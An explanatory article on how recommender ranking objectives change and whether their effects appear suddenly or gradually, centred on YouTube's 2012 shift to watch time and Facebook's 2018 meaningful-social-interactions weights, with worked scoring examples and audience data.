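# Step changes in recommender ranking objectives and their social effects

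## How a feed is ranked, and what a step change would be

A recommender system, or recommender, is the software that decides which posts or videos a platform shows each user, and in what order. YouTube's home page, the Facebook and Instagram feeds and the "For You" timeline on X all use one. Engineers set the recommender to maximise a quantity called its ranking objective, and platforms sometimes replace that quantity or reweight its parts. The two best-known cases are YouTube's move from clicks towards watch time in 2012 and Facebook's adoption in 2018 of "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), a weighted count of comments, reactions, reshares and similar actions. Critics have blamed such changes for worse content and angrier politics. It is less clear whether these effects, where they exist, appear suddenly when the new version launches or build up too gradually for anyone to date them.

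### From candidates to a score

In *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat*, Mosseri (2018), then the head of Facebook's News Feed, summarized the process in four elements: an inventory of stories, signals about them, predictions of what the user will do, and a score. Facebook (2021) later described the system in more technical detail. When a user opens the app, the system gathers the posts that friends, groups and pages have shared since the last visit, plus recent ones the user missed. A lightweight model cuts this pool to about 500 posts. For each remaining post, neural networks estimate the probability of actions such as liking, commenting and sharing. The system combines those probabilities into one score, sorts the posts by it, and then adjusts the order for variety, so that the feed is not one video after another.

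The combining step is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight by which the system multiplies that probability. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, give the same sum for Instagram's current feed, though the live version also multiplies some groups of terms.

X has published the weights it uses to rank posts. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) dates the release of the working values to 13 August 2026, and Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* confirms that the published code includes them. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned commentary on that code, counts about sixty predictions per post. It gives a like a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, and copying the link 40 times the weight of a like, or 20.

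Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a user has a 10% chance of liking post A, a 1% chance of replying to it and a 0.1% chance of copying its link. For post B the chances are 4%, 3% and 0.1%. With weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 20 for a copied link, post A scores 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.12 and post B scores 0.02 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.19, so B ranks first although the user is less likely to like it. If the platform cuts the reply weight from 5 to 1, the scores become 0.08 and 0.07, and A ranks first even though the posts and predictions are the same.

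The weights in X's ranking formula multiply the chance that a particular viewer will act on a post, for example by liking or reporting it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the formula contains no counts of likes or reports received. Readers of the code often misunderstand this, and a claim spread that one report, weighted at −234, cancels 468 likes. The chance that a viewer will report a post is usually tiny, and a rare action needs a large weight to affect the order at all.

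### The objective as a proxy

YouTube tells creators that its system aims for long-term viewer satisfaction and goes by what people watch, skip, search for, like, dislike or mark "not interested". Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* says that the company wants people to see content they enjoy, and that its models help select the content they are "most likely to engage with". Platforms can log clicks but not enjoyment, so they rank by a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want. The usual proxy is engagement, which means recorded user actions such as clicks, likes, comments, reshares and viewing time.

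Predicted engagement is only loosely tied to what users value. On Instagram, Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between the predicted chance of a like and the viewer's own past rate of liking, so a high prediction often reflects a viewer who likes nearly everything. Facebook says it surveys users about which interactions they find meaningful and uses the answers to guide its weights. This helps, but an action can be an excellent sign of value and still be hard to predict. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) treats the choice of weights as a balance between how faithfully a behaviour reflects what the user values and how noisy the model's prediction of it is.

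Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a platform ranks posts by comments because comments used to accompany real conversation, the feed fills with whatever draws comments, and the number of comments becomes a worse measure of conversation.

This can happen in two ways. The ranker can select existing posts whose count is high for the wrong reasons, and it starts doing so as soon as the formula changes. Producers (anyone who posts for an audience, whether a creator, a publisher, a party or a politician) can also notice which posts spread and make more like them, which is slower because both steps take time.

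### How a change reaches users

A change normally begins as an A/B test, in which the platform randomly assigns some users to the new version and others to the old one, then compares the two groups. Tests that decide a launch typically run for one to two weeks, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a paper from a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. The recent Instagram experiments ran for twelve to seventeen days, with 3% of traffic in each arm.

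If the results look good, the changed system is released to users, either all at once or in stages. A staged rollout might go to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, with engineers watching for problems at each stage. A new term in Instagram's formula is a configuration change that, in the words of Chen and colleagues, "ships in hours and reverts as fast". Predictions keep changing after a release because the models learn from logs of what users did, and those logs now record behaviour on the new feed. Each retraining therefore changes the predictions again, without any further decision about the objective.

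Platforms also keep a holdout group of users on an older version so that analysts can measure the combined effect of many small changes. These comparisons usually span six to twelve months, and long-term results can contradict short-term ones. Facebook once gave a random group of users a ranking formula with fewer quality terms. Cunningham and colleagues report that after a month those users were more active by most metrics, with about 0.4% more posts viewed, but after two years they were less active.

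Both methods compare viewers with other viewers, which is a serious limitation for studying step changes. Producers post to the test and control groups alike, so when they change what they make, both groups see the result and the comparison largely misses it. Cunningham and colleagues attach this caveat to the platforms' long-running tests of chronological feeds, which measured effects on viewers but left out producers and peers.

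### Three kinds of change

The first kind is a new goal measure. The platform starts ranking by something it had ignored or barely counted, as YouTube did with watch time and Facebook with MSI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a platform can maximise something: company-wide targets such as daily users, team targets that analysts check against a holdout group, the metrics that decide whether a feature launches, and the predicted actions inside the ranking formula. An executive can announce a new company-wide target while engineers take months to work it into the formula, in which case the change in the ranking objective has no single date.

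New weights on the old measures are much more common. When Twitter (now X) published its formula in 2023, New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) relayed an interpretation in which a like was worth half a retweet and a reply 27 retweets. A reply was therefore worth 54 likes, compared with 10 in the August 2026 code, though the ratios are not strictly comparable because the model behind the probabilities has also changed. Some reweightings are abrupt. For original posts between people who follow each other, X now adds a bonus that raises the reply weight from 5 to 20. Others are gradual. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Mick, an X user who reads each release of the code, reports that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in four steps, though nobody seems to have checked his figures independently. Instagram tunes its weights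 continuously. Facebook also kept editing MSI after its launch. The leaked papers catalogued in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, include notes on planned changes for 2020 and a debate over how much a sticker posted as a comment should count.

The remaining kind of step change is a better model for the same goal. The code that PPC Land (2026) covered in January 2026 uses Phoenix, a model that X derived from Grok, the language model of its sister company xAI. X describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements, as Twitter's score was in 2023. The objective need not change when the model improves, and outsiders rarely learn when this has happened. As the predictions get closer to what users will do, the feed optimizes the same proxy more strongly.

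### Four places where a step could appear

A step is a lasting jump in level within days or weeks of a release. A ramp is a change that accumulates over months or years and has no single date. The same release can produce a step in one place and a ramp in another, so it helps to distinguish four places.

The objective is the easiest to date, because somebody edits a file. Even so, a long run of small edits makes a ramp.

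A feed is recomputed almost every time a user requests it (X may reuse a scored pool of posts for three minutes), so a new formula reorders what users see almost as soon as it reaches them. A staged rollout spreads the change over days or weeks. The change may be small or limited to one kind of post. One Instagram launch raised views of posts outside the video viewer by 2.21%, while the number of sessions (visits to the app) stayed flat.

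Producers need to find out that the ranking has changed before they adapt what they make to it. Some platforms announce changes, and professional publishers check their traffic daily, but an amateur may take a year to shift towards the kind of video that does well, or may never do so.

Finally, a ranking change may affect what people feel and believe. Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. They warn that this does not prove there is no effect, partly because publishers say they respond to ranking in ways that experiments on individual viewers do not capture.

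A step in one of these places need not produce a step in the next. In one Instagram experiment, Chen and colleagues compared a ranking formula that included two terms for the chance that a viewer shares a post outside the app to one that had neither. The terms raised outside shares by 59% but sessions by only 0.088%, so a study that measured only visits would have needed Instagram's very large samples to detect any effect.

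A gradual change in ranking could also, at least in principle, have a sudden effect. A weight could rise slowly for a year with little visible result until a new format becomes worthwhile for a publisher, which then switches its whole output in a month.

### A jump and a ramp in one formula

A small model shows why the two are hard to tell apart afterwards. All its numbers are invented. Let the effect of a release on some outcome, t months later, be

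effect(t) = J + A(1 − e^(−t/τ))

J is the immediate jump that occurs when the ranker picks differently from existing posts. A is the producers' adaptation, which grows from zero toward its full size at a pace set by τ (tau). After τ months, producers have made about 63% of their eventual adaptation. With τ = 6, we can compare a release that is half jump and half adaptation with one that is all adaptation.

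| Months after release | J = 10, A = 10 | J = 0, A = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 11.5 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 16.3 | 12.6 |
| 12 | 18.6 | 17.3 |
| 24 | 19.8 | 19.6 |

The gap between the half-jump and the pure ramp is 10e^(−t/6) points, with t in months, so it falls from 10 points on the day of the release to little more than one at the first anniversary. A yearly survey with a two-point margin of error cannot separate them. Even a perfectly accurate yearly survey would not settle it, because τ is also unknown, and a pure ramp with τ = 4.5 reaches the same 18.6 after twelve months as the half-jump. Weekly data would do much better, since one week after the release the half-jump would be at 10.4 and the pure ramp at 0.8.

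An A/B test would also distinguish the two releases. If producers adapt to the platform as a whole, their changes reach the test and control groups equally, so the test would show an effect of about 10 for the first release and about 0 for the second. Even if the test ran for two years, it would still show about 0 for the second release, while the outcome across the platform rose to nearly 20.

The formula oversimplifies in at least two ways. First, it assumes that J lasts. Instagram launched one change that raised sessions by 0.066%, but after the other weights had been retuned around it for eight weeks, Chen and colleagues could no longer detect that gain, although the change still raised the time people spent on the feed. Second, the formula assumes one release at a time. If a platform makes ten changes in ten months, each with J = 1 and no adaptation, the ten steps will look like a slope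 in the yearly figures.

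## YouTube's move from views to watch time, and after

In March 2012, YouTube switched the ranking of its suggested videos from clicks to watch time, and in October it started doing the same for its search results. The engineer in charge has described the March change as an overnight shock, but audience estimates from outside the company support only part of that account.

### The system of 2011

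Cristos Goodrow, a former Google search executive, took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011. He recalled in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) that the team valued views above everything else when he arrived. Engineers trained the recommender to maximise clicks, and views surged. In January 2012 YouTube (2012) announced that it had passed four billion views a day worldwide, 30% more than eight months earlier.

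YouTube's team found that many users hopped from one video to the next instead of finishing long ones. Someone who searched for footage of a recent fight might click on a thumbnail of a punch and get a video of a man talking about the fight in his living room. A user who opened four wrong videos before the right one produced five views, while a user who found the right one immediately produced one. Worse recommendations could therefore increase views, which the engineers were trying to maximise.

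Before the change, some creators were making a living from videos that Goodrow considered misleading. One had quit his job to make them, and after the change he called Goodrow to complain that he would have to go back to work.

Goodrow's team decided that a user who keeps watching a video is probably getting more out of it than one who keeps clicking. Measuring watch time also suited the business, because YouTube can show more advertisements to people who watch longer. Goodrow does not seem to have treated the two motives as separate.

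### The dates of the switch

YouTube first publicly announced the move to watch time in *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012), which its British creator blog carried on 12 March. Until then, YouTube had chosen the videos beside the player and on the home page by how many clicks they received, which it compared to suggesting a television show because people had briefly flipped to it. From the following week, time watched would be the leading signal, although clicks would still count.

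Taken literally, the date on the British blog post puts the switch in the week of 19 March. But Goodrow told Business Insider that it happened on 15 March, and MediaPost's *As Views Plummet, YouTube Focuses on Engagement* (2012) reports that the trade magazine Ad Age gave the same date in May 2012. The British blog was probably reprinting an American post from the week before. It also reprinted YouTube's August explanation of the change late, on 6 September (YouTube 2012). So 15 March is the best date for the switch in suggested videos. A week after the announcement, YouTube's *Analytics Engagement Report Available for Download* (2012) offered partner channels their first watch-time report.

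In an August post, YouTube explained that it wanted videos that lengthened the whole viewing session, and was not simply adding up the minutes spent on each video. Suppose video A holds a viewer for six minutes before she closes the site, while video B holds her for three minutes but leads to ten more minutes of viewing elsewhere on YouTube. A has twice the watch time of B, but B produces 13 minutes of session time and A only six. YouTube also mentioned creators who had already begun to shorten or lengthen their videos to suit the new system, and advised against both.

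YouTube changed search last. Business Insider reports that search and recommendations changed together on 15 March, but YouTube's own posts contradict this, and Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* gives the same order as the posts. The archive of the creator blog shows that YouTube (2012) announced the search change on 12 October, a day after it added time watched to the statistics that creators see. That date marks only the start of the change, because YouTube wrote that it had "started adjusting" the results. The company reported that viewers in its experiments clicked less and watched more, but it gave no numbers.

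### Did minutes per view jump?

On 15 May 2012 Softpedia (2012) reported that people watched 3.95 minutes per video on average, up from 2.96 in March 2011 and 3.39 in January 2012. If the latest figure is for May, the average rose by about 0.04 minutes a month up to January and by 0.14 a month afterwards, which looks like good evidence for a step change.

However, the dates appear to be wrong. The figures match US estimates by the audience measurement company Comscore for Google's sites, where YouTube accounts for most of the viewing. Comscore (2012) estimated that 157.2 million people watched 21.9 billion videos on these sites in December 2011, at 471.9 minutes per person. That works out to 3.39 minutes per video, so the "January" figure is almost certainly December's, which Comscore published on 17 January. The same calculation for March 2012, using estimates published on 19 April (Comscore,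 2012), gives 3.94. The last figure therefore seems to be for March, which included only 17 days after the switch.

The table shows the same calculation for the other months for which totals are at hand. January's figures come from Comscore (2012). Bizcommunity's *Top 10 video content properties by unique viewers* reprints the February table, and Tubefilter's *November ComScore Rankings Released; Should Google Be Worried?* (2012) quotes the July and November figures. The figures for April and May 2012 come from Comscore's own releases, and those for April 2013 from another Bizcommunity reprint. The table uses daily rates because the months differ in length.

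| Month | Videos per day (millions) | Minutes per video | Minutes per day (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2011 | 706 | 3.39 | 2.4 |
| January 2012 | 601 | 3.66 | 2.2 |
| February 2012 | 575 | 3.70 | 2.1 |
| March 2012 (switch on the 15th) | 506 | 3.94 | 2.0 |
| April 2012 | 567 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| May 2012 | 568 | 3.98 | 2.3 |
| July 2012 | 629 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| November 2012 | 403 | 4.8 | 1.9 |
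| April 2013 | 434 | 4.8 | 2.1 |

Minutes per video rose more slowly after the switch than just before it. They rose by 0.31 between December and February, or about 0.16 a month, and by 0.28 between February and May, or about 0.09 a month. The largest monthly gain came in January, when YouTube had announced no change to its ranking. The average had climbed much more slowly in the autumn. Bizcommunity's *September 2011 US online video rankings* reprints totals that work out at about 3.3 minutes per video, though that month's survey also covered universities.

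There may still have been a small step in March. Average minutes per view went from 3.70 in February to about 4.0 in April and then held, so a lasting jump of up to 0.3 minutes, or 8%, would fit the data. That is much less than Goodrow's account implies. He described views falling by about 20% in one day. If total viewing time had held steady, minutes per view would have risen by a quarter, to about 4.6.

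Views do not show a lasting fall of that size either. Most of the 28% drop since December that the press was reporting by May had happened by February, when the monthly total was already down 24%, though MediaPost, summarising Ad Age, called the drop an expected side effect of the move away from clicks. Daily views dropped another 12% in March but were almost back at their February level in April, when Comscore counted 17 billion videos, or about 567 million a day. A lasting cut of a fifth would have left about 460 million a day.

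Goodrow may still be right. His chart presumably came from YouTube's own logs, whereas Comscore's estimates cover only home and work locations in one country and count each segment of a long programme as a separate video. A sharp fall that lasted a few weeks would also fit both sources. But the evidence for a one-day plunge is his account and the chart that Business Insider printed.

YouTube also claimed in August that the time people spent watching across the site had increased "immediately". By Comscore's estimates, daily minutes fell slightly in March, rose in April and stayed at that level in May, when the average viewer watched 462.7 minutes over the month (Comscore, 2012). The rise is consistent with YouTube's claim, but viewing had been even higher in December, under the old system. The Ad Age story, as quoted in 1x57's *YouTube is dropping in monthly views*, presented a 57% rise in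 total minutes over a year as a sign that the change was working. That year ended in March 2012, so nearly all of the growth came before the new ranking.

Ad Age reported that the average YouTube view had grown by one minute, to four minutes. Business Insider, citing Adweek, later reported incorrectly that it had grown from one minute to four, which made the change look even larger.

It is unclear what happened in January. Softpedia dated the shift of focus to the start of the year, and YouTube wrote in March that it had been experimenting, so some users may have received the new ranking early. TweakTown's *YouTube views falling as time spent increases* mentions that YouTube also invested $100 million in content channels, partly to encourage longer viewing. Better programmes would lengthen the average view even without a change in ranking.

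The effect of the search change on 12 October 2012 is no easier to isolate. Between July and November, minutes per video rose from 4.2 to 4.8, while the number of videos viewed fell by more than a third. Time per viewer also fell, from 525 minutes to 377, but most of that decline came before the change, since VideoNuze's *YouTube's Monthly Time Per Viewer Has Been a Roller Coaster Ride* gives 419 minutes for September. The same article reports that time per viewer in September was 10.9% higher than a year earlier on YouTube and 19.8% higher across all the sites that Comscore tracked. But most of the other big sites lost time per viewer over that year, so YouTube did better than most of its peers.

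Comscore's series is also a poor test of what viewers gained, because minutes per view can rise either when people watch for longer or when fewer of them open a video and leave at once. If 20 of every 100 views last 0.3 minutes and the other 80 last 4.2, the average is 3.4 minutes. Without the 20 short views, the average is 4.2, although nobody is watching any longer. YouTube would count that as a success, perhaps rightly, since users avoided some disappointing clicks.

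### A billion hours a day

Late in 2012, YouTube's managers made watch time a company-wide target, setting a goal of one billion hours watched per day by the end of 2016. Goodrow and Susan Wojcicki, YouTube's chief executive when the book was published, recount this in John Doerr's *Measure What Matters* (2018). In August 2012 YouTube had reported more than four billion hours a month, or about 130 million a day, so watch time had to grow seven- or eightfold in four years. The company reached the goal in October 2016 and announced it the following February.

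A target for total watch time puts pressure on many teams. Engineers working on search, the phone app and video loading speed could all be judged by the hours they added, and they could add hours without changing the ranking objective. More people were also buying smartphones and getting faster connections. The growth in watch time is therefore a poor guide to the effect of ranking.

The public figures for these years are too sparse to show the effect of any one release. Business Insider reported that watch time was growing by 50% a year, had passed 300 million hours a day by December 2014 and, according to an unnamed source, had passed 500 million by July 2015. All of these figures come directly or indirectly from inside the company.

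Watch time drew the same kind of criticism as clicks had. Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'*, report that critics inside and outside YouTube blamed it for rewarding outlandish and offensive videos. Researchers have since studied whether YouTube's recommendations radicalise viewers, with mixed results.

### From expected minutes to satisfaction

Google engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin described the watch-time system in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016). One neural network narrows millions of videos down to a few hundred for each user, and a second ranks those by expected watch time per impression (each showing of a video's thumbnail).

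The second network learns from past impressions, some of which led to a click. The engineers trained it with a form of logistic regression, a method for estimating the odds of a yes-or-no event, here a click. They gave each clicked impression a weight equal to the minutes watched and each unclicked one a weight of 1. If a video has N impressions, k clicks and watch times T₁ to Tₖ, the odds that the network learns are

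odds = (T₁ + … + Tₖ) / (N − k)

The true average watch time per impression has the same numerator as the odds but divides by N, the number of impressions. When few impressions lead to clicks, the two are nearly equal, so the odds can serve as a prediction of minutes watched.

In a hypothetical example, two videos each get 1,000 impressions. An honest one gets 50 clicks and 4 minutes of watch time per click, or 200 minutes. Dividing by the 950 impressions without a click gives odds of 0.21. A misleading one gets 200 clicks of 0.3 minutes each, or 60 minutes, and its odds are 60/800 = 0.075. The misleading video would rank first by clicks, with four times as many, but the honest one ranks first by odds, which are almost three times as high. The odds only approximate average watch time per impression, and they overstate it more for videos with high click rates. They exceed the misleading video's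 true average of 0.06 by 25%, and the honest one's 0.20 by only 5%.

The new system was a better model for a goal YouTube had adopted four years earlier. Covington and colleagues add that the company constantly tuned the final objective in response to live tests. Outsiders learned about the system from a conference paper, and the system has no launch date comparable to 15 March 2012.

The move towards satisfaction is just as hard to date. A YouTube spokeswoman told Bergen and Shaw that the company had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it measured from viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. The first detailed public description was *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019). The system it describes predicts clicks and watch time as measures of engagement, and actions such as likes and dismissed recommendations as measures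 of satisfaction. It combines these predictions by weighted multiplication, and engineers tune the weights by hand.

The same paper addresses a feedback loop that arises in any such system. Users tend to click on the top recommendation partly because it is at the top. Training on those clicks treats the model's earlier choices as evidence of what people like, so the model repeats them. Zhao and colleagues added a small separate network to estimate how much position contributed to a click, so that the main model's predictions could exclude that effect.

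Likes and surveys are proxies too. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, told Bergen and Shaw that extreme channels get glowing responses from their loyal viewers. She pointed to Red Ice TV, which critics accuse of promoting white supremacy. Its five most recent videos had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Viewers can also act together to dislike a video, as crowds did with YouTube's own review of 2018 to protest its policies.

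In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend "borderline" content less often, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting fake miracle cures. Human reviewers rate sample videos, and the company trains software on their ratings. The videos remain available through search and subscriptions. YouTube was manually correcting the results of its ranking objective, because neither watch time nor satisfaction had pushed these videos down.

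By December 2019 YouTube claimed that Americans were spending 70% less time watching such videos through recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to. This is a large effect if accurate, but the company did not publish the list of videos or the starting level of watch time. It credited more than thirty changes made over the year, so the decline may well have been gradual rather than sudden.

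Bergen and Shaw reported in April 2019 that YouTube had introduced two more internal measures over the previous two years. One tracked the total time people spent on the site, including reading and posting comments. The other, "quality watch time", was meant to identify viewing that did more than keep people on their phones. According to people familiar with the plans, both measures influenced recommendations, search results, advertising and payments to creators, but the company had not decided how to calculate quality. It would not tell the reporters whether it had abandoned plain watch time.

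### The objective and the counter in 2026

YouTube's help page for creators gives long-term satisfaction as its aim but still lists watch time among the signals, both in minutes and as a share of the video's length. The share matters more for short videos and the minutes for long ones. Someone who watches 40 seconds of a 50-second clip has seen 80% of it, while someone who watches 8 minutes of a 40-minute documentary has seen only 20% but has watched for twelve times as long. YouTube uses hundreds of signals, and likes and dislikes count "somewhat". In search, it also considers which videos draw the most engagement for a given query.

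YouTube's stated ranking objective has moved from clicks to watch time to viewer satisfaction. Unlike X, YouTube does not publish its ranking weights, so outsiders cannot tell how much each of the three counts in 2026 or whether the balance has changed recently.

Since 24 August 2026, YouTube's public view counter has counted a view from the first frame of any video, with no minimum watch time, according to RedShark News' *YouTube changes unsettle creators as now it changes how views are counted*. YouTube had already made this change in 2025 for Shorts, its short vertical videos. The company presented the rule as a clearer measure of reach for creators and sponsors, and did not announce any accompanying change to ranking. Creators' earnings still depend on "engaged" views and watch hours, which YouTube calculates separately.

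A change in how views are counted can look like a change in behaviour. Suppose 100 people start a video, 30 of them leave within seconds, and together they watch for 280 minutes. If the old rule ignored those 30, it counted 70 views averaging 4 minutes. The new rule counts 100 views averaging 2.8 minutes. Views rise 43% and minutes per view fall 30%, though viewers behaved the same. Anyone who extends the 2012 series past August 2026 will find a step caused by the new counting rule, not by ranking.

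In *YouTube views are down (don't panic)*, Geerling noticed in 2025 that his displayed views had fallen while likes and watch time had held up, and he suspected that YouTube was testing a different way of counting views. In 2026 Search Engine Journal reported figures from Metricool, a social media analytics company, in which the average view had shortened from 3.98 to 2.51 minutes, in data that predate the August rule. But total minutes watched per post had risen by 11%, which implies about 76% more views per post, so the shorter average did not mean that people were watching less.

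## Facebook's 2018 change to meaningful social interactions

On 11 January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would show more posts that get friends and relatives talking to each other. Facebook did not publish the point values behind its new measure, meaningful social interactions (MSI). They became public in autumn 2021, when news organisations reported on internal documents from Frances Haugen, a product manager who had left the company that May. Many internal memos document the change, but there are very few public figures from before and after the release, which is nearly the reverse of the evidence on YouTube's move to watch time.

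### Why Facebook changed its ranking

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook all fell through 2017, according to leaked memos described in Hagey and Horwitz's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Wall Street Journal, September 2021). Posts that people wrote or photographed themselves, which the company called "original broadcast" posts, had been declining for years despite Facebook's attempts to stop it. Staff feared that people would eventually leave. A data scientist said in 2020 that the teams who studied the decline never found the cause, though they suspected that video and other professional content contributed.

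Facebook publicly said it made the change for users' well-being. Two of its researchers, Ginsberg and Burke, had published a review of the evidence in December 2017, which Fortune (2017) summarised. People who exchanged messages, posts and comments with close friends reported less depression and loneliness, while people who clicked more likes and links reported worse mental health. These are correlations, which may arise because lonely people use Facebook differently. Ginsberg and Burke also attributed much of the benefit to one-to-one contact, but MSI would count comments under public posts too.

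Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice and said he expected time spent and some measures of engagement to fall. The memos show that Facebook also wanted other measures to rise, especially comments and original posts. Axios did report at the time that Facebook would stop treating time spent as its measure of success and look instead at engagement such as comments. But the company did not tell the public that those measures had been falling.

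In an internal training video, an employee said that Facebook had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. These two reasons for the change are compatible as long as whatever increases comments is also good for users.

### Setting the points

The News Feed team adopted meaningful interactions as its goal in November 2017 and had a set of weights by 21 December. Metz's CNN Business article *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes how staff did this work in a little over a month. The team surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about whether the person commented, liked or shared. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare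 as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

Staff also looked at experiments in which some posts received a few extra likes and others a few extra comments, and used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write. The points therefore partly measured how well each kind of feedback kept people posting, which is different from how much they valued it.

These were the weights for the first half of 2018:

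| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry") | 5 |
| Reshare with no text added | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. A message or reshare also qualified if it included a photo or video. Metz's account differs from the Journal's on events, for which the Journal's Hagey and Horwitz report 5 points for a reply to an invitation and 30 for a significant RSVP. The two accounts may be based on documents from different dates.

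Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and 0.3 if they were strangers. This fits the survey's finding that who interacts matters most. The 30 points for a reshare with a comment are less consistent with the survey, since many respondents saw little value in reshares. Jenna Burrell, director of research at the non-profit Data & Society, told Metz that the research seemed limited because the note did not mention asking users about the content of posts or comments.

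### Two posts under the new points

Suppose one post gets 200 likes. Another gets 20 likes, 15 reactions and 10 long comments. The first has more than four times as many interactions, but the second scores higher:

- first post: 200 × 1 = 200
- second post: 20 × 1 + 15 × 5 + 10 × 30 = 20 + 75 + 300 = 395

So the order of the two posts flips. Ten comments account for three-quarters of the second post's points, and they count the same whether the commenters are congratulating the author or insulting each other.

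The relationship multipliers can reverse this order. If friends supplied all the interactions on both posts, the second post's quarrel scores 395 and easily beats the first post's 200 likes. If the second post's interactions came instead from people who only share a group with the author, it scores 395 × 0.5 = 197.5 and narrowly loses. If they came from strangers, it scores 118.5. On a publisher's page, where readers mostly do not know each other, the multiplier would lower likes and comments alike, so a post full of arguments would still beat one with more likes and no discussion.

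Facebook measured success by adding up these points for what users had done, but the feed ranks posts by predicted actions. In the January announcement, *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) told users that Facebook would predict which posts they might want to interact with their friends about and show those higher. If a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of leaving a reaction and a 0.5% chance of writing a long comment, the expected MSI from showing it once is 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.30. Half of that comes from the long comment, which the viewer would write only once in 200 showings.

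The ranking formula may not have used exactly the same numbers as the success measure. Hagey and Horwitz describe the points as a way of measuring success, while Merrill and Oremus (2021), in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, treat the reaction weights as part of the ranking algorithm. Either way, MSI was a goal for product managers, a test for launches and a target of the feed's predictions.

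### Downstream MSI

The new system also included a term called "downstream MSI", which raised a post in someone's feed if Facebook predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed down a chain of reshares.

Suppose Facebook is choosing between two posts to show a user called Ann. One is a friend's holiday photo, which Ann is quite likely to like or comment on. Its expected MSI from Ann is 0.6, and she will not reshare it. The other is a furious post about an election, with an expected MSI from Ann of only 0.3. But there is a 2% chance that she reshares it, in which case 200 of her friends will see it and each will produce an expected 0.3 points. The downstream part is 0.02 × 200 × 0.3 = 1.2, and the total is 1.5. Ann sees the election post first because of what her friends might do with it, although she would have been more interested in the photo. (The numbers are invented,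 and the real model was surely more complicated.)

Facebook's researchers concluded that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares. A ranking term that rewarded long reshare chains would therefore tend to promote such material, even if nobody intended it and its predictions were perfectly accurate.

### One announcement and many dates

Facebook introduced the change gradually. Reuters, in Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018), reported that Facebook began changing its filter on the day of the announcement, as the first of a series of changes. John Hegeman of Facebook told Refinery29 (2018) that the ranking change would roll out over weeks, as part of a bigger shift over several months. In April the company was still explaining the change to users, and Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced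 a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, summed up the aim as less "consuming media in isolation".

Part of the change may have come earlier. Facebook introduced the five reaction emojis in February 2016, and a year later it announced that they would count slightly more than likes, according to The Next Web's *Facebook now ranks your ❤️️’s above your ?’s* (2017). Merrill and Oremus found that reactions actually counted five times as much as likes, and they date this weighting to 2017. But a report on the same leaked documents, carried by Canal Meio, describes the fivefold weight as part of a plan that Facebook was still finishing in late 2017. If Merrill and Oremus are right about the date, comparing feeds before and after January 2018 will miss any effects the weighting had already had. Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, told the Journal that political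 videos had begun to do worse by the middle of 2017.

A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", since the company had already ranked posts by likes, comments and shares. She added that before launch it had run three tests on a subset of users, each applying the scale at a different strength. Her account supports the view that MSI was a large reweighting of existing measures. But Facebook had also changed the goal it used to judge its product managers, and the Journal called MSI one of the biggest changes the company had made to the algorithm.

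In his announcement, Mosseri warned Pages (the accounts of publishers, businesses and public figures) that they might lose reach, video viewing and referral traffic. Pages whose posts people rarely commented on would lose most. He also gave live video, which drew six times as many interactions as ordinary video, as an example of what would work, so producers did not have to discover the new incentive for themselves. Merrill and Oremus later found that the internal weight on live video had at times reached 600 times the base value. According to one document, that contributed to the very rapid spread of several poor-quality videos.

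### What Facebook's tests found

By the company's own measures, the change worked. Tests in August 2018 showed that people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but that comments were falling more slowly and daily users were mostly up. The November 2019 research note that Metz describes is more positive, crediting MSI with increases during 2018 in likes and comments between users, as well as in daily users and revenue.

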